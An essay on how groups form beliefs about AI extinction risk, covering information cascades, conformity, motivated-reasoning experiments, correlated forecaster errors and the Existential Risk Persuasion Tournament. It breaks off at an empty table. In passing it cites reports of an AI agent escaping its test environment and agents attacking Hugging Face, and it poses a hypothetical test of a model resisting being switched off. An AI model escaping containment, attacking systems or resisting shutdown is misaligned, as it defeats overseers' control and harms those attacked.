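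The comments beneath the letter are more informative than the names. Shengjia Zhao of Meta expects "unprecedented social and safety risks". Laura Weidinger writes that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Stephanie Chan writes that the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised her over ten years in the field, which is first-hand evidence. She also mentions that many prominent leaders have supported being able to slow down, so their example may have influenced her too. Signatories who give separate reasons are less likely to be in a cascade, but only a few did so. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on the evening of 28 July, the day the letter appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, 70 of whom had left a public comment.

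In the same copy, 267 signatories (24%) were anonymous. They could not have signed to improve their public reputation, and presumably some of them feared that signing under their own names would harm them. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of sincere support than most of the named ones. The evidence is still imperfect, because a colleague who passed on the letter may have known who signed it.

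The timing counts against the idea that publicity produced most of the support. The programmer Willison later put the total at 1,324 signatories in a count on his blog, so about 86% of them had signed by the end of the first day. News coverage and public praise can't have persuaded many of those people. Pressure inside the companies could have, because employees were circulating the letter privately beforehand.

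That pressure probably differed between companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed the letter, and the company publicly supported it on the day it appeared. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. An employee of either company who signed was agreeing with management, and might even please a superior by doing so. Google responded with a general statement about its commitment to safety. If its leaders were less enthusiastic about the letter, a Google employee's signature is stronger evidence of conviction.

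The best test would be an anonymous poll of everyone at these companies, including those who didn't sign. Suppose half the staff of one company signed. If half also support the letter in the poll, and they are mostly the people who signed, the signatures reflected what people already thought. If only a third support it, some people signed under pressure. If three-quarters do, many supporters stayed silent even after their chief executive had made it safe to speak. Without such a poll, we can't even compare the number of signatures with the number of people who read the letter and refused to sign. The same is true of a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It attracted over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

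Competition, and not only embarrassment, may have kept the companies quiet earlier. The letter describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. An executive who was certain of the danger, and knew that every rival was too, could still have a reason to carry on until the others agreed to stop. Common knowledge would help here too, but it would not be enough without a way to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.

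### Conformity among the worried

The smoke experiment suggests that conformity can keep frightened people quiet, but a group can also talk its members into concern. Franzen and Mader's students followed the actors in both directions, and the people in Grace's second film left promptly when a warden told them to.

Grace imagines a smoky building where the first person to leave risks their reputation, but each person who follows makes leaving easier. Eventually there are two crowds, one inside and one in the car park, and each begins to look down on the other. People care mostly about criticism from their own side, so those inside are embarrassed to express fear, while those in the car park are embarrassed to express too little or none. Grace thinks something similar has happened with climate change and Covid. Someone who joins the worried side at that stage is conforming, even if its members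 still think of themselves as a brave minority.

On the forum where Yudkowsky's own essay appeared, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky and his allies assumed AI would overtake people very quickly, and asked what evidence there was. Readers voted the comment below zero. One reader objected to the downvotes because he did not want people to feel punished for asking. Another said the commenter should have looked into the subject before making such a strong claim. The voters may have been irritated by a careless comment, or they may have been penalising someone for doubting what regular readers took for granted. A newcomer who saw only the score could easily have learned to keep similar doubts to himself.

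All three causes of agreement can occur in a group like Ruth's. If many of her friends privately put the chance of extinction at 1% but each believes the rest put it at 20%, that is pluralistic ignorance. If only Ruth has doubts and she hides them to be invited back, that is normative conformity. If they all took the 20% figure from two people they respect, who had both taken it from the same essay, that is a cascade.

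The same questions would help Ruth find out which it is. She could ask each friend separately for their estimate, a guess at what the others would say, and the estimate they would have given before they met. The last answer would also help detect a selection effect, because people who were already worried when they joined did not get their worry from the group. She could then look for a time when a respected member lowered their estimate in front of everyone. If the others asked for the reasons and kept treating that person as before, it is probably safe to disagree. If nobody has ever done it, she can't tell from the group's unanimity whether its members are convinced or are keeping their doubts to themselves.

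## Telling biased reasoning from honest updating

Even if Ruth finds out how her friends came to agree, she may still wonder whether they, and the people who laugh at them, treat new evidence fairly. Two honest people can read the same news about AI and end up further apart than before if they start from different beliefs, even though this may look like bias.

### Ann and Ben

Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster this century that nobody can stop, and Ben thinks there is a 2% chance. Both read a report that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment. Ann trusts the report and thinks it is four times as likely if the claim about disaster is true as if it is false, so her likelihood ratio is 4. Ben suspects hype, because he thinks AI companies like to make their products sound powerful. He puts the chance of such a report at 88% if the claim is true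 and 80% if it is false, so his likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.80, or 1.1.

Each multiplies their odds by their likelihood ratio. Ann's odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, so her credence rises to 50%. Ben's go from 1:49 to 1.1:49, so his rises to 2.2%. Reading the report widened the gap between them from 18 percentage points to about 48, though neither wanted any particular answer.

Ben's suspicion explains only a small part of why the gap grew. If he had trusted the report as much as Ann did, his odds would have gone to 4:49, a credence of 7.5%, and the gap would still have grown to about 42 points. The same evidence moves a credence of 20% by many more points than a credence of 2%. To tell whether two people gave a report the same weight, an observer should therefore compare the factor by which their odds changed, not how many points they moved.

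Ben's suspicion may also follow honestly from his starting beliefs. Suppose he and Ann both think a news site is equally likely to be accurate or careless, and that a careless site would predict disaster whatever the facts. The site then predicts disaster, which an accurate site would do only if disaster were coming. Ann puts the chance of disaster at 20%, so for her the chance that the site is accurate and predicts disaster is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the chance that it is careless and predicts disaster is 0.5. Her trust in the site falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. The same calculation lowers Ben's trust to 2%, so he has good reason to give the site's next report less weight than she does. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it may be rational to discard information far from what one already believes.

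Ben may still be biased. The arithmetic is the same whether he arrived at his figure of 80% because he remembers years of exaggerated stories about AI or because his friends make fun of people who believe such stories.

### Why reactions to evidence reveal so little

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) modeled people who want both to be right and to reach a particular conclusion. He showed that for every such person, there could be an unbiased person with different starting beliefs who would hold exactly the same beliefs after any piece of evidence.

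For example, Clara's evidence supports a credence of 20% in the claim about a disaster, but she doesn't want her colleagues to call her a doomer. This wish divides her odds by 12.25, which lowers her credence to 2%. Omar has no such wish, and his evidence supports 2%. They both read a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Clara's evidence now supports even odds, but her wish again divides them by 12.25, so she ends up at 7.5%. Omar's odds go from 1:49 to 4:49, which is also 7.5%. Their credences would continue to match whatever they read next, so nobody could tell from their reactions which of them was biased.

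The result also means that people can't clear themselves of bias by showing that their answers fit Bayes' rule, which updates odds by multiplying them by likelihood ratios. Even if all of Clara's answers fit the rule, that would be no evidence that her wish hadn't affected them.

An honest person may have to answer no to the common challenge, "Would you have believed that study if it had found the opposite?" Someone who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely should find an alarming result more surprising than a reassuring one, and should check it more carefully. The same reasoning applies to a reassuring result for someone who expects a disaster.

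To detect a motive, researchers need a comparison in which people's honest starting beliefs make no difference. One approach is to let people set their own standard in advance. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe how Lilley and Wheaton compared people's reactions to the same information presented as fact and as a hypothetical. People have less reason to defend themselves against something that may not be true. Participants changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unwelcome.

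Someone could have tried this on Daniel by asking him in June 2026 what his credence in extinction would be if AI agents attacked another company during a test. If he had said 3% then, but still said 1% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he would have needed to explain the difference. He might have had a good reason, since a real event comes with details that he could not have considered in June. Someone could ask Ruth the same question about a safety test that went better than she expected.

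### Skill with numbers

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on whether clever people are better at protecting their group's beliefs. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results. Some participants read that it came from a trial of a skin cream, and others read that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The largest numbers suggested the wrong answer, and participants had to compare proportions to find the right one.

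Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill to defend what their group believes. If that were generally true, we would have reason to trust Daniel's engineers or Ruth's friends less on AI because they are clever.

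Later studies have supported only part of this. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, also found that people read such tables in line with their opinions, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) did not find the link with numerical ability in a large probability sample of Americans either.

A different kind of test also counts against Kahan's conclusion. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. It then calculated how far each person's beliefs should have moved in response to political information and compared this with how far they did move. The more analytic participants ended up closer to the calculated answer and showed little sign of greater political bias.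 The safest assumption is that intelligence neither protects people from bias about AI nor makes them especially prone to it.

The weaker finding, that people do worse when the right answer is unwelcome, also has a problem. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examine two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods as having reached a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. Both designs are meant to change only what participants want to believe, but they also change what participants have reason to believe. A person who has long thought gun bans useless has reason to suspect an error in a table appearing to show that they work.

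Experiments on AI could easily have the same fault. If engineers found a warning about extinction more convincing from a respected engineer than from a campaigner, the cause could be either normative or informational influence.

### Paying people to be accurate

Some political disagreement disappears when people are paid to answer accurately. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties usually differ, and in some cases for admitting that they didn't know. The payments greatly reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found that incentives for accuracy also reduced party differences in answers about the economy.

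Bullock and his colleagues interpreted the part of the gap that payments removed as cheerleading, meaning that people had given answers that flattered their party without fully believing them. Payments therefore help separate what people believe from what they say. If Ruth's friends predicted ten serious AI accidents next year when nothing was at stake, but four when they could win money, the first number was partly a show of loyalty. The engineers who joked about killer machines might also give moderate forecasts if money were at stake.

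A person who has sincerely come to believe what they wanted to believe will give the same answer even when paid to be accurate. If payment narrows the gap between people's answers, the part that remains may come from motivated beliefs, different starting points or different information. Payment also works only for questions that researchers can settle soon, such as the number of accidents next year, and a person could be accurate about those and still be biased about extinction.

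### Thaler's test

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which differences in people's starting beliefs should have no effect. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. He expected Republicans to want the answer to be high and Democrats to want it to be low.

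Each participant gave a median estimate, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the answer was either greater or less than their estimate. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either True News, whose messages were always true, or Fake News, whose messages were always false. Participants didn't know which source had sent their message, and they had to state the probability that it was True News.

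Suppose a participant whose estimate is 50 sees the message "greater than 50". She thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 50, in which case True News would send this message, and a 50% chance that it is below 50, in which case Fake News would. Each source is equally likely to send the message, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of "less than 50". If she initially thought True News and Fake News were equally likely, she should answer 50% after either message.

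Each message in Thaler's experiment tells a participant whether the answer is greater than or less than her own estimate, so it makes no difference whether she estimated 30 or 70. If she trusts "greater than" messages more than "less than" messages, she therefore can't justify this by her prior beliefs. Thaler's explanation is that she treats the answer she wants as if it were extra evidence.

Participants had a financial reason to be honest. Their answers earned points, and points raised their chance of a $10 bonus. If a participant gave a probability *a* that the message was true, she earned 100 × (1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if it was true and 100 × (1 − *a*²) if it wasn't. Someone who thought the chance was 50% would earn 75 points for certain by saying so. If she said 90% instead, she would earn either 99 or 19 points, an average of 59.

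Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 people who passed his attention checks. On nine political topics, including climate change and gun laws, they rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

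A gap of 9 points is real but moderate. If it were centred on 50%, people would put the chance at 54.5% for a welcome message and 45.5% for an unwelcome one. That equals a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the answer they wanted, far less than the ratio of 4 that Ann gave to a single report. A bias of this size would barely change a belief about AI if it occurred once, but it could change the belief a great deal if it occurred many times over several years.

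Thaler also found that people trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics. This makes sense if their wishes had already affected their estimates. A person who wants the murder rate to be high will tend to guess too high, so the True News message will be that the rate is lower, which is unwelcome, and the Fake News message will be that it is higher still.

### The same test with an AI forecast

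Researchers could adapt Thaler's design to AI as long as they knew the answer and the participants did not. Suppose they have run 200 tests of whether a new AI model lets people switch it off, and have kept the results secret. They ask participants to forecast how many tests the model resisted in. Ruth says 40 and Daniel says 6. Each then sees a message saying either that the true number is higher than their forecast or that it is lower, and judges whether the message is true.

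The table gives invented results for 400 safety researchers and 400 product engineers, each of whom saw one message.

| Group | Average trust in "higher" | Average trust in "lower" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 58% | 49% | +9 points |
| Product engineers | 50% | 56% | −6 points |

On these numbers, both groups are biased. The safety researchers more readily believe that the model is more dangerous than they had thought, and the engineers more readily believe that it is less dangerous. The safety researchers may want to have been right, or want their work to matter, without wanting the model to be dangerous. The test doesn't show which of these motives they have, or whether the engineers' preference comes from money or status.

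The results also don't show which group made the better forecast. If the model resisted in 45 of the 200 tests, the safety researchers could be more biased than the engineers and still be closer to the truth. Even if one group had shown no difference, its members might have copied their forecasts from one another. Thaler's test would miss such an information cascade because it detects only a wish that affects how people read a new message.

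Before accepting this reading, the researchers should ask everyone a neutral question, such as the length of a river. If people trust "higher" more than "lower" there too, they may just favor large numbers. The researchers should also consider whether people stated their real median. Suppose Ruth privately thinks there is a 70% chance that the number is above 40, but says 40 to sound moderate. She would then have good reason to trust "higher" more than "lower", but would look biased. Anonymity and payment should reduce this problem, and Thaler's checks suggested that misreported medians did not explain his results.

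The method needs many participants. Thaler had 7,902 judgements on political topics, which gave his 9-point gap a standard error of 0.6 points. If judgements about AI varied as much as his did, the standard error for 400 judgements would be roughly 0.6 × √(7,902/400), or 2.7 points. The safety researchers' gap would be clearly significant and the engineers' gap only just significant. For one person who answered ten questions, the standard error would be about 17 points, so the test couldn't show whether Daniel in particular was biased.

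### Giving people a side to argue

Thaler's messages are artificial, since real news about AI doesn't tell readers whether their own estimate was too high. Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most researchers now agree a good test has to change people's motives experimentally. Little and Nunnari did this with ordinary political information and used the order in which people received it to look for bias.

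If Ann is unbiased and learns two facts about an AI system, she should reach the same credence whichever she learns first. But if one of the facts gives her a reason to want a certain conclusion, it can distort how she reads the other only if it comes first.

In their first study, Little and Nunnari used real proposals from American ballots that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They told participants that certain politicians from one party had endorsed a proposal, and gave reasons for or against it. Some participants saw the endorsement before the reasons and others saw it afterwards. An endorsement from a participant's own party influenced their intended vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when they matched the endorsement.

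Endorsements had no more influence when they came before the reasons than when they came after. People who sincerely think their own party supports better policies have good reason to be influenced by its endorsement. That would explain the results without any motivated reasoning, although many people would take them as proof of partisan bias.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari gave no information about parties. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal and showed everyone the same four pieces of information about it. When participants learned their side after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. When they learned their side first, the difference was nearly 12%, because knowing which side they had to defend changed what they took from the information.

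It is less clear how this happened. Participants' beliefs began to drift towards their assigned side while they were still reading, and this drift accounted for about half of the order effect, but the researchers chose this analysis only after they had the data. In the planned memory test, people remembered helpful information only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

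If the result applies to AI, it is a reason for caution about anyone whose role is to argue for one side. A campaigner who reads a new safety report to write a press release already knows which side to take, as does a company lobbyist. A guest who agrees to defend one side in a public debate about AI doom may come to believe it more strongly while preparing. An observer could ask such people what they thought before they took on the role.

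Researchers could test whether arguing about AI causes bias by assigning people to argue that the attack on Hugging Face does or does not make human extinction more likely. Everyone would read the same four facts about the attack, but half would learn their side before reading and half afterwards. If the two sides ended up with very different beliefs only among those who learned their side beforehand, arguing would be a cause of bias and not just something that people with strong beliefs enjoy.

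### Experiments on AI in Germany and Britain

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used tables like Kahan's to test whether Germans' opinions of AI affected how they read evidence about it. In the first study, 1,692 adults saw satisfaction figures for two ways of processing parking permit applications. One had 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants, and the other had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The second was better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, although it had fewer satisfied applicants in total.

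Some participants saw a table comparing clerks with an AI system, and the researchers varied which had the better results. Others saw a table comparing "Municipality A" with "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to prefer either answer. Everyone had already answered questions about their attitudes to AI, including how useful they found it and whether it made them uncomfortable.

Attitudes had no effect on how people read the neutral table. When the table was about AI, participants whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 points more likely to choose it than participants who saw the neutral version, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. People who liked AI tended to miss when the clerks had done better, and people who disliked AI tended to miss when the AI had done better.

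A second study, with 2,464 adults, compared self-driving cars with ordinary cars, and an AI program with psychiatrists who predicted whether prisoners would reoffend. The results for cars were similar. For reoffending, hostile attitudes to the right answer made people less accurate, but favourable attitudes didn't make them more accurate. Whether people wanted stricter regulation of AI mattered much less, except for reoffending. The weaker effect may be partly because the researchers' questions about regulation did not fit together well, so they had to rely on just one.

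The experiments show that attitudes to AI can change how people interpret a table of numbers, but they are weaker evidence that wanting a particular conclusion is the cause. Participants chose the right answer about parking permits only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so many probably didn't work out the proportions. Someone who can't interpret the table and already thinks AI is unreliable might sensibly guess that the clerks did better. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that people may have treated the data as a claim from a source they had reason to doubt. They suggest varying whether the table comes from an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

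People can also judge an AI system by whether it agrees with them. In three studies with a total of 804 participants, Liu and Moore (2025, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*) described AI systems that had detected a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions, such as a bank manager who rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples, or a judge who ruled unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants trusted the AI more, and were more willing to have the person investigated, when its finding fitted their politics, even after the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI. Here too, people who think a certain kind of prejudice is common have an honest reason to believe a system that reports it.

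These experiments concern parking permits, cars and courts, where people can count successes and failures, which they can't do for the extinction claim. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so we can't assume that AI researchers would respond in the same way. Researchers' knowledge might help them read evidence correctly, but many of them have argued about AI for years, and Little and Nunnari suspect that the people who spend the most time arguing about politics are the most likely to process information in a biased way.

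### Does concern about AI divide by party?

Americans' concern about AI in October 2025 mostly did not follow party lines, though many of their disputes about risk do. *What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. for the research group Clearer Thinking, reports a survey of 403 Americans who rated how much 16 possible harms worried them, from misinformation to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their average level of concern. Age, sex, income, politics and the other characteristics in the analysis together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

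In two small exceptions, more conservative participants worried less about inequality caused by AI (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The parties disagreed about both subjects before anyone connected them with AI, so conservatives may have been applying their usual views on inequality.

The absence of an overall effect is less conclusive than it seems, because the analysis included measures of general, fiscal and social conservatism at once. People who score high on one usually score high on the others, which makes it hard to detect the separate effect of any of them. The answers about individual harms are better evidence, since 14 of the 16 had at most a negligible correlation with conservatism. But an average of 16 worries is weak evidence about worry over extinction, and only ten of the participants called themselves experts on AI.

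Party differences may have grown in 2026, when AI risk became a subject of congressional politics. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 68% of likely voters backed a pause, so support was not confined to one party. If voters were split evenly between the parties, at least 36% of one side must have backed the pause, even if everyone on the other side did. But the total would be 68% whether the parties stood at 70% and 66% or at 95% and 41%. The poll also asked about a policy, while Clearer Thinking asked about worries. These two surveys therefore can't show whether concern became more partisan during the year. To find out, researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions, by party, from before and after the events of that summer.

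If a party gap appears, it won't by itself be evidence of motivated reasoning. Republicans and Democrats hear about AI from different politicians and news programmes, and they may honestly trust their own side's more. The ballot experiment shows that an endorsement can have a large effect without any sign of bias in how people read the arguments.

Party may also be the wrong identity to study. *Key Insight*, from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that few ordinary people define themselves by an ideology. Their political outlook is useful to researchers mainly because it indicates which groups they belong to. Ruth and Daniel might vote for the same party even though their circles reward opposite views of AI.

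An experiment on AI risk could therefore use the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" in place of Democrat and Republican. Engineers and safety researchers would read the same short argument about whether people can control advanced AI, and would be told either before or after reading it that its author was a doomer or an accelerationist. If the label changed readers' opinions equally in both cases, they might just be judging how reliable such authors are. If it changed their opinions more when they learned it first, loyalty probably affected how they read the argument.

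## Deciding how much the agreement of others counts

Like most people, Ruth and Daniel don't have time to check every argument about AI risk, so they rely on others for much of what they believe. That isn't a bias in itself. Agreement among a hundred people can be strong evidence for a claim, but it is much weaker evidence if they are all repeating one person's opinion.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about perfectly rational people who start with identical priors, the credences they had before they saw any evidence. If they have common knowledge of one another's present credences and rationality, their credences must be equal. If the theorem applied to Ruth, at 8%, and Daniel, at 1%, each should treat the other's number as a sign of evidence they lack, and keep adjusting until they agree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about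 acting against the judgement of one's peers, notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. People may also be unable to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

Ruth and Daniel probably had different priors, and both have reason not to say exactly what they think around others, so the theorem doesn't require them to agree. Each should still move towards the views of people who have evidence they lack, understand it well and say what they think.

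### Counting independent opinions

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and we take the average. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, a measure of how large the errors typically are, and let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors. At *r* = 0, one person's mistake tells us nothing about anyone else's. At *r* = 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For people with unrelated errors it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group is only as accurate as this many independent people:

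*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| People in the group | Worth at *r* = 0 | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each person but not the errors they share. If *r* is the correlation between any two members' errors, the group's average never counts for more than the average of 1/*r* independent people, however large the group is. At *r* = 0.3, four outsiders with unrelated errors would count for more than a thousand members of the group.

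The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and estimates the same thing, and that we take a plain average. If we know that a group leans in one direction, we should correct for that first. The correlation, *r*, must be between people's errors, not their opinions, since people may agree because they are all right. To measure it, we would need many questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. We can only ask where people got their views. If they read the same essays, trained under the same professors or work for the same company, *r* is probably well above zero. In an information cascade, everyone after the first few speakers adds no new information.

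The value of *r* can matter more than the number of people. Suppose Daniel gives the extinction claim a 1% chance, then meets a hundred safety researchers who all accept it, and that one of their opinions alone would justify doubling his odds. If their errors were independent, he would double his odds a hundred times and become practically certain. At *r* = 0.1 he should double them about nine times, which takes him to 85%, and at *r* = 0.3 only about 3.3 times, which takes him to 9%.

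### How a field acquires its consensus

People in a field can also agree because of who joins it. Suppose that 1,000 computer science graduates have read the same arguments about AI, and that 200 of them are worried about extinction. Of those 200, 100 go into AI safety and 20 go into capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful. Of the other 800, 40 go into safety and 400 go into capabilities.

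Safety then has 100 worried and 40 unworried recruits, so 71% are worried, while capabilities research has 20 worried and 400 unworried, so 5% are worried. Nobody has learned anything since graduating, but people in each field can now cite a consensus among their colleagues. Among all the graduates, 20% were worried, but newcomers hear only about their own field. In safety, they hear that most people who study the danger take it seriously, and in capabilities research, they hear that most people who build AI do not.

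The same thing happens in other fields. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, though most philosophers don't, and believers have more reason to take up the subject. But specialists may also know something that others don't. Some of the worried graduates might have been worried because they understood the arguments better than their classmates did, in which case their choice of career reflects knowledge as well as fear.

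An observer can separate selection from learning by asking people what they believed when they entered the field and what changed their minds. The 40 unworried graduates who took safety jobs are especially informative. If 30 of them became worried within five years and could name the experiments that persuaded them, the field's consensus would deserve more weight. If they could only say that everyone around them was worried, conformity would better explain the change. The 20 worried graduates in capabilities research could answer the same questions.

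### Deference among effective altruists

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with long experience of the effective altruism movement, made a similar case about his own community in 2023. He thought selection affected which arguments people heard, because a small and intelligent group had worked hard to find reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe, while no comparable group had put the same effort into finding reasons against it. A newcomer who compared the two sets of arguments would therefore find the alarming ones more impressive, even if the truth lay elsewhere. He thought selection also affected who stayed, since people who found the arguments convincing became more involved in the movement, and people who didn't drifted away and took their objections with them.

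A defender could reply that the other side has never lacked money or talent. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and could pay for counter-arguments, and critics such as LeCun reach large audiences. That weakens the claim about effort, although a famous critic who gives an interview may not have worked through the arguments as patiently as someone who studies them for a living. A defender could also say that an argument's history doesn't make it wrong. This is true, and it helps someone who has checked the argument step by step, but not someone who believes the conclusion because so many clever people in the movement do.

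Other members of the movement have argued about whether such deference is a fault. In 2017 Gregory Lewis defended it in an essay on epistemic modesty. He wrote that people should give their own opinions no special weight just because they are their own, and should usually adopt the view of the relevant experts. But if everyone did this, they might all end up deferring to one another. Lewis therefore distinguished between what a person would believe on their own assessment and what they believe after taking everyone else's into account.

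Keeping your own estimate separate from the one you reach after allowing for other people's views prevents double counting. Suppose Ruth's own reading leads her to 2%, but she moves to 8% because her friends say 20%. If she then tells them "8%", a friend may take her number as independent evidence for worry, though most of it came from him and her other friends. She would do better to say that she gets 2% from the arguments and 8% after allowing for her friends' views. If everyone in a group gave both numbers, the group could average the estimates based on the arguments alone and see how much of its agreement came from members adjusting to each other.

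### Academics and forecasters

The same doubts apply to academic machine learning. People who enjoy building AI systems are more likely to enter the field than people who dread them, and those who become very worried may leave for safety research. The academics who remain have read many of the same papers and learned from their field to distrust speculation. If *r* is 0.1, the thousands who answer a survey about extinction provide about as much evidence as ten independent people. Their answers vary widely, which suggests that they aren't all copying one source, but most of them could still share an error.

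Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, may share a different error. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mention a project comparing superforecasters with other forecasters in which the average question was open for 214 days. Most things change little in that time, so such contests probably reward people who expect little change. That habit is sensible for questions about next spring's election, but if AI does bring abrupt change, superforecasters could all be wrong in the same direction.

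Good forecasters don't all agree about AI. Samotsvety, a forecasting group to which Sempere belonged, has published much higher estimates of AI risk than most superforecasters give. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and understood the technology better, but also warned that the two groups' questions were hard to compare. Samotsvety members' ties to effective altruism could also explain their higher estimates.

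### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, researchers now at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-stage tournament with 169 participants to find out whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The two types met for discussion only later. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

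The organisers couldn't pay participants for being right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for "intersubjective" accuracy, meaning how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts of these risks and that the organisers wanted to make such beliefs explicit. He added that both the superforecasters and the experts might be wrong.

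In the table, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Even the median AI expert, who put the chance of extinction at 3%, would have rejected the extinction claim. The two groups were much further apart on AI than on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants.

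Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so Sempere's worry about selection applies to many of the experts. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, which would make them more likely to accept arguments for extinction risk. The commenter proposed giving everyone a personality test, which would be a good way to check.

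The wording of the questions may have added the same error to everyone's answers, which surveying more people would not remove. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. He may be right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply an estimate by a thousand.

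People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of accuracy about the distant future. The skill could also come from having typical opinions. People often assume that others think as they do, so those who hold common opinions will tend to guess the group's opinions well, whether or not the group is right.

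### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the results thought the superforecasters had not understood the arguments about AI, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and his colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

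The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first of the concerned participants, and the researchers found others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

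The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk. Over eight weeks, participants debated on a private forum and had a video call every fortnight with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. They earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

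| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
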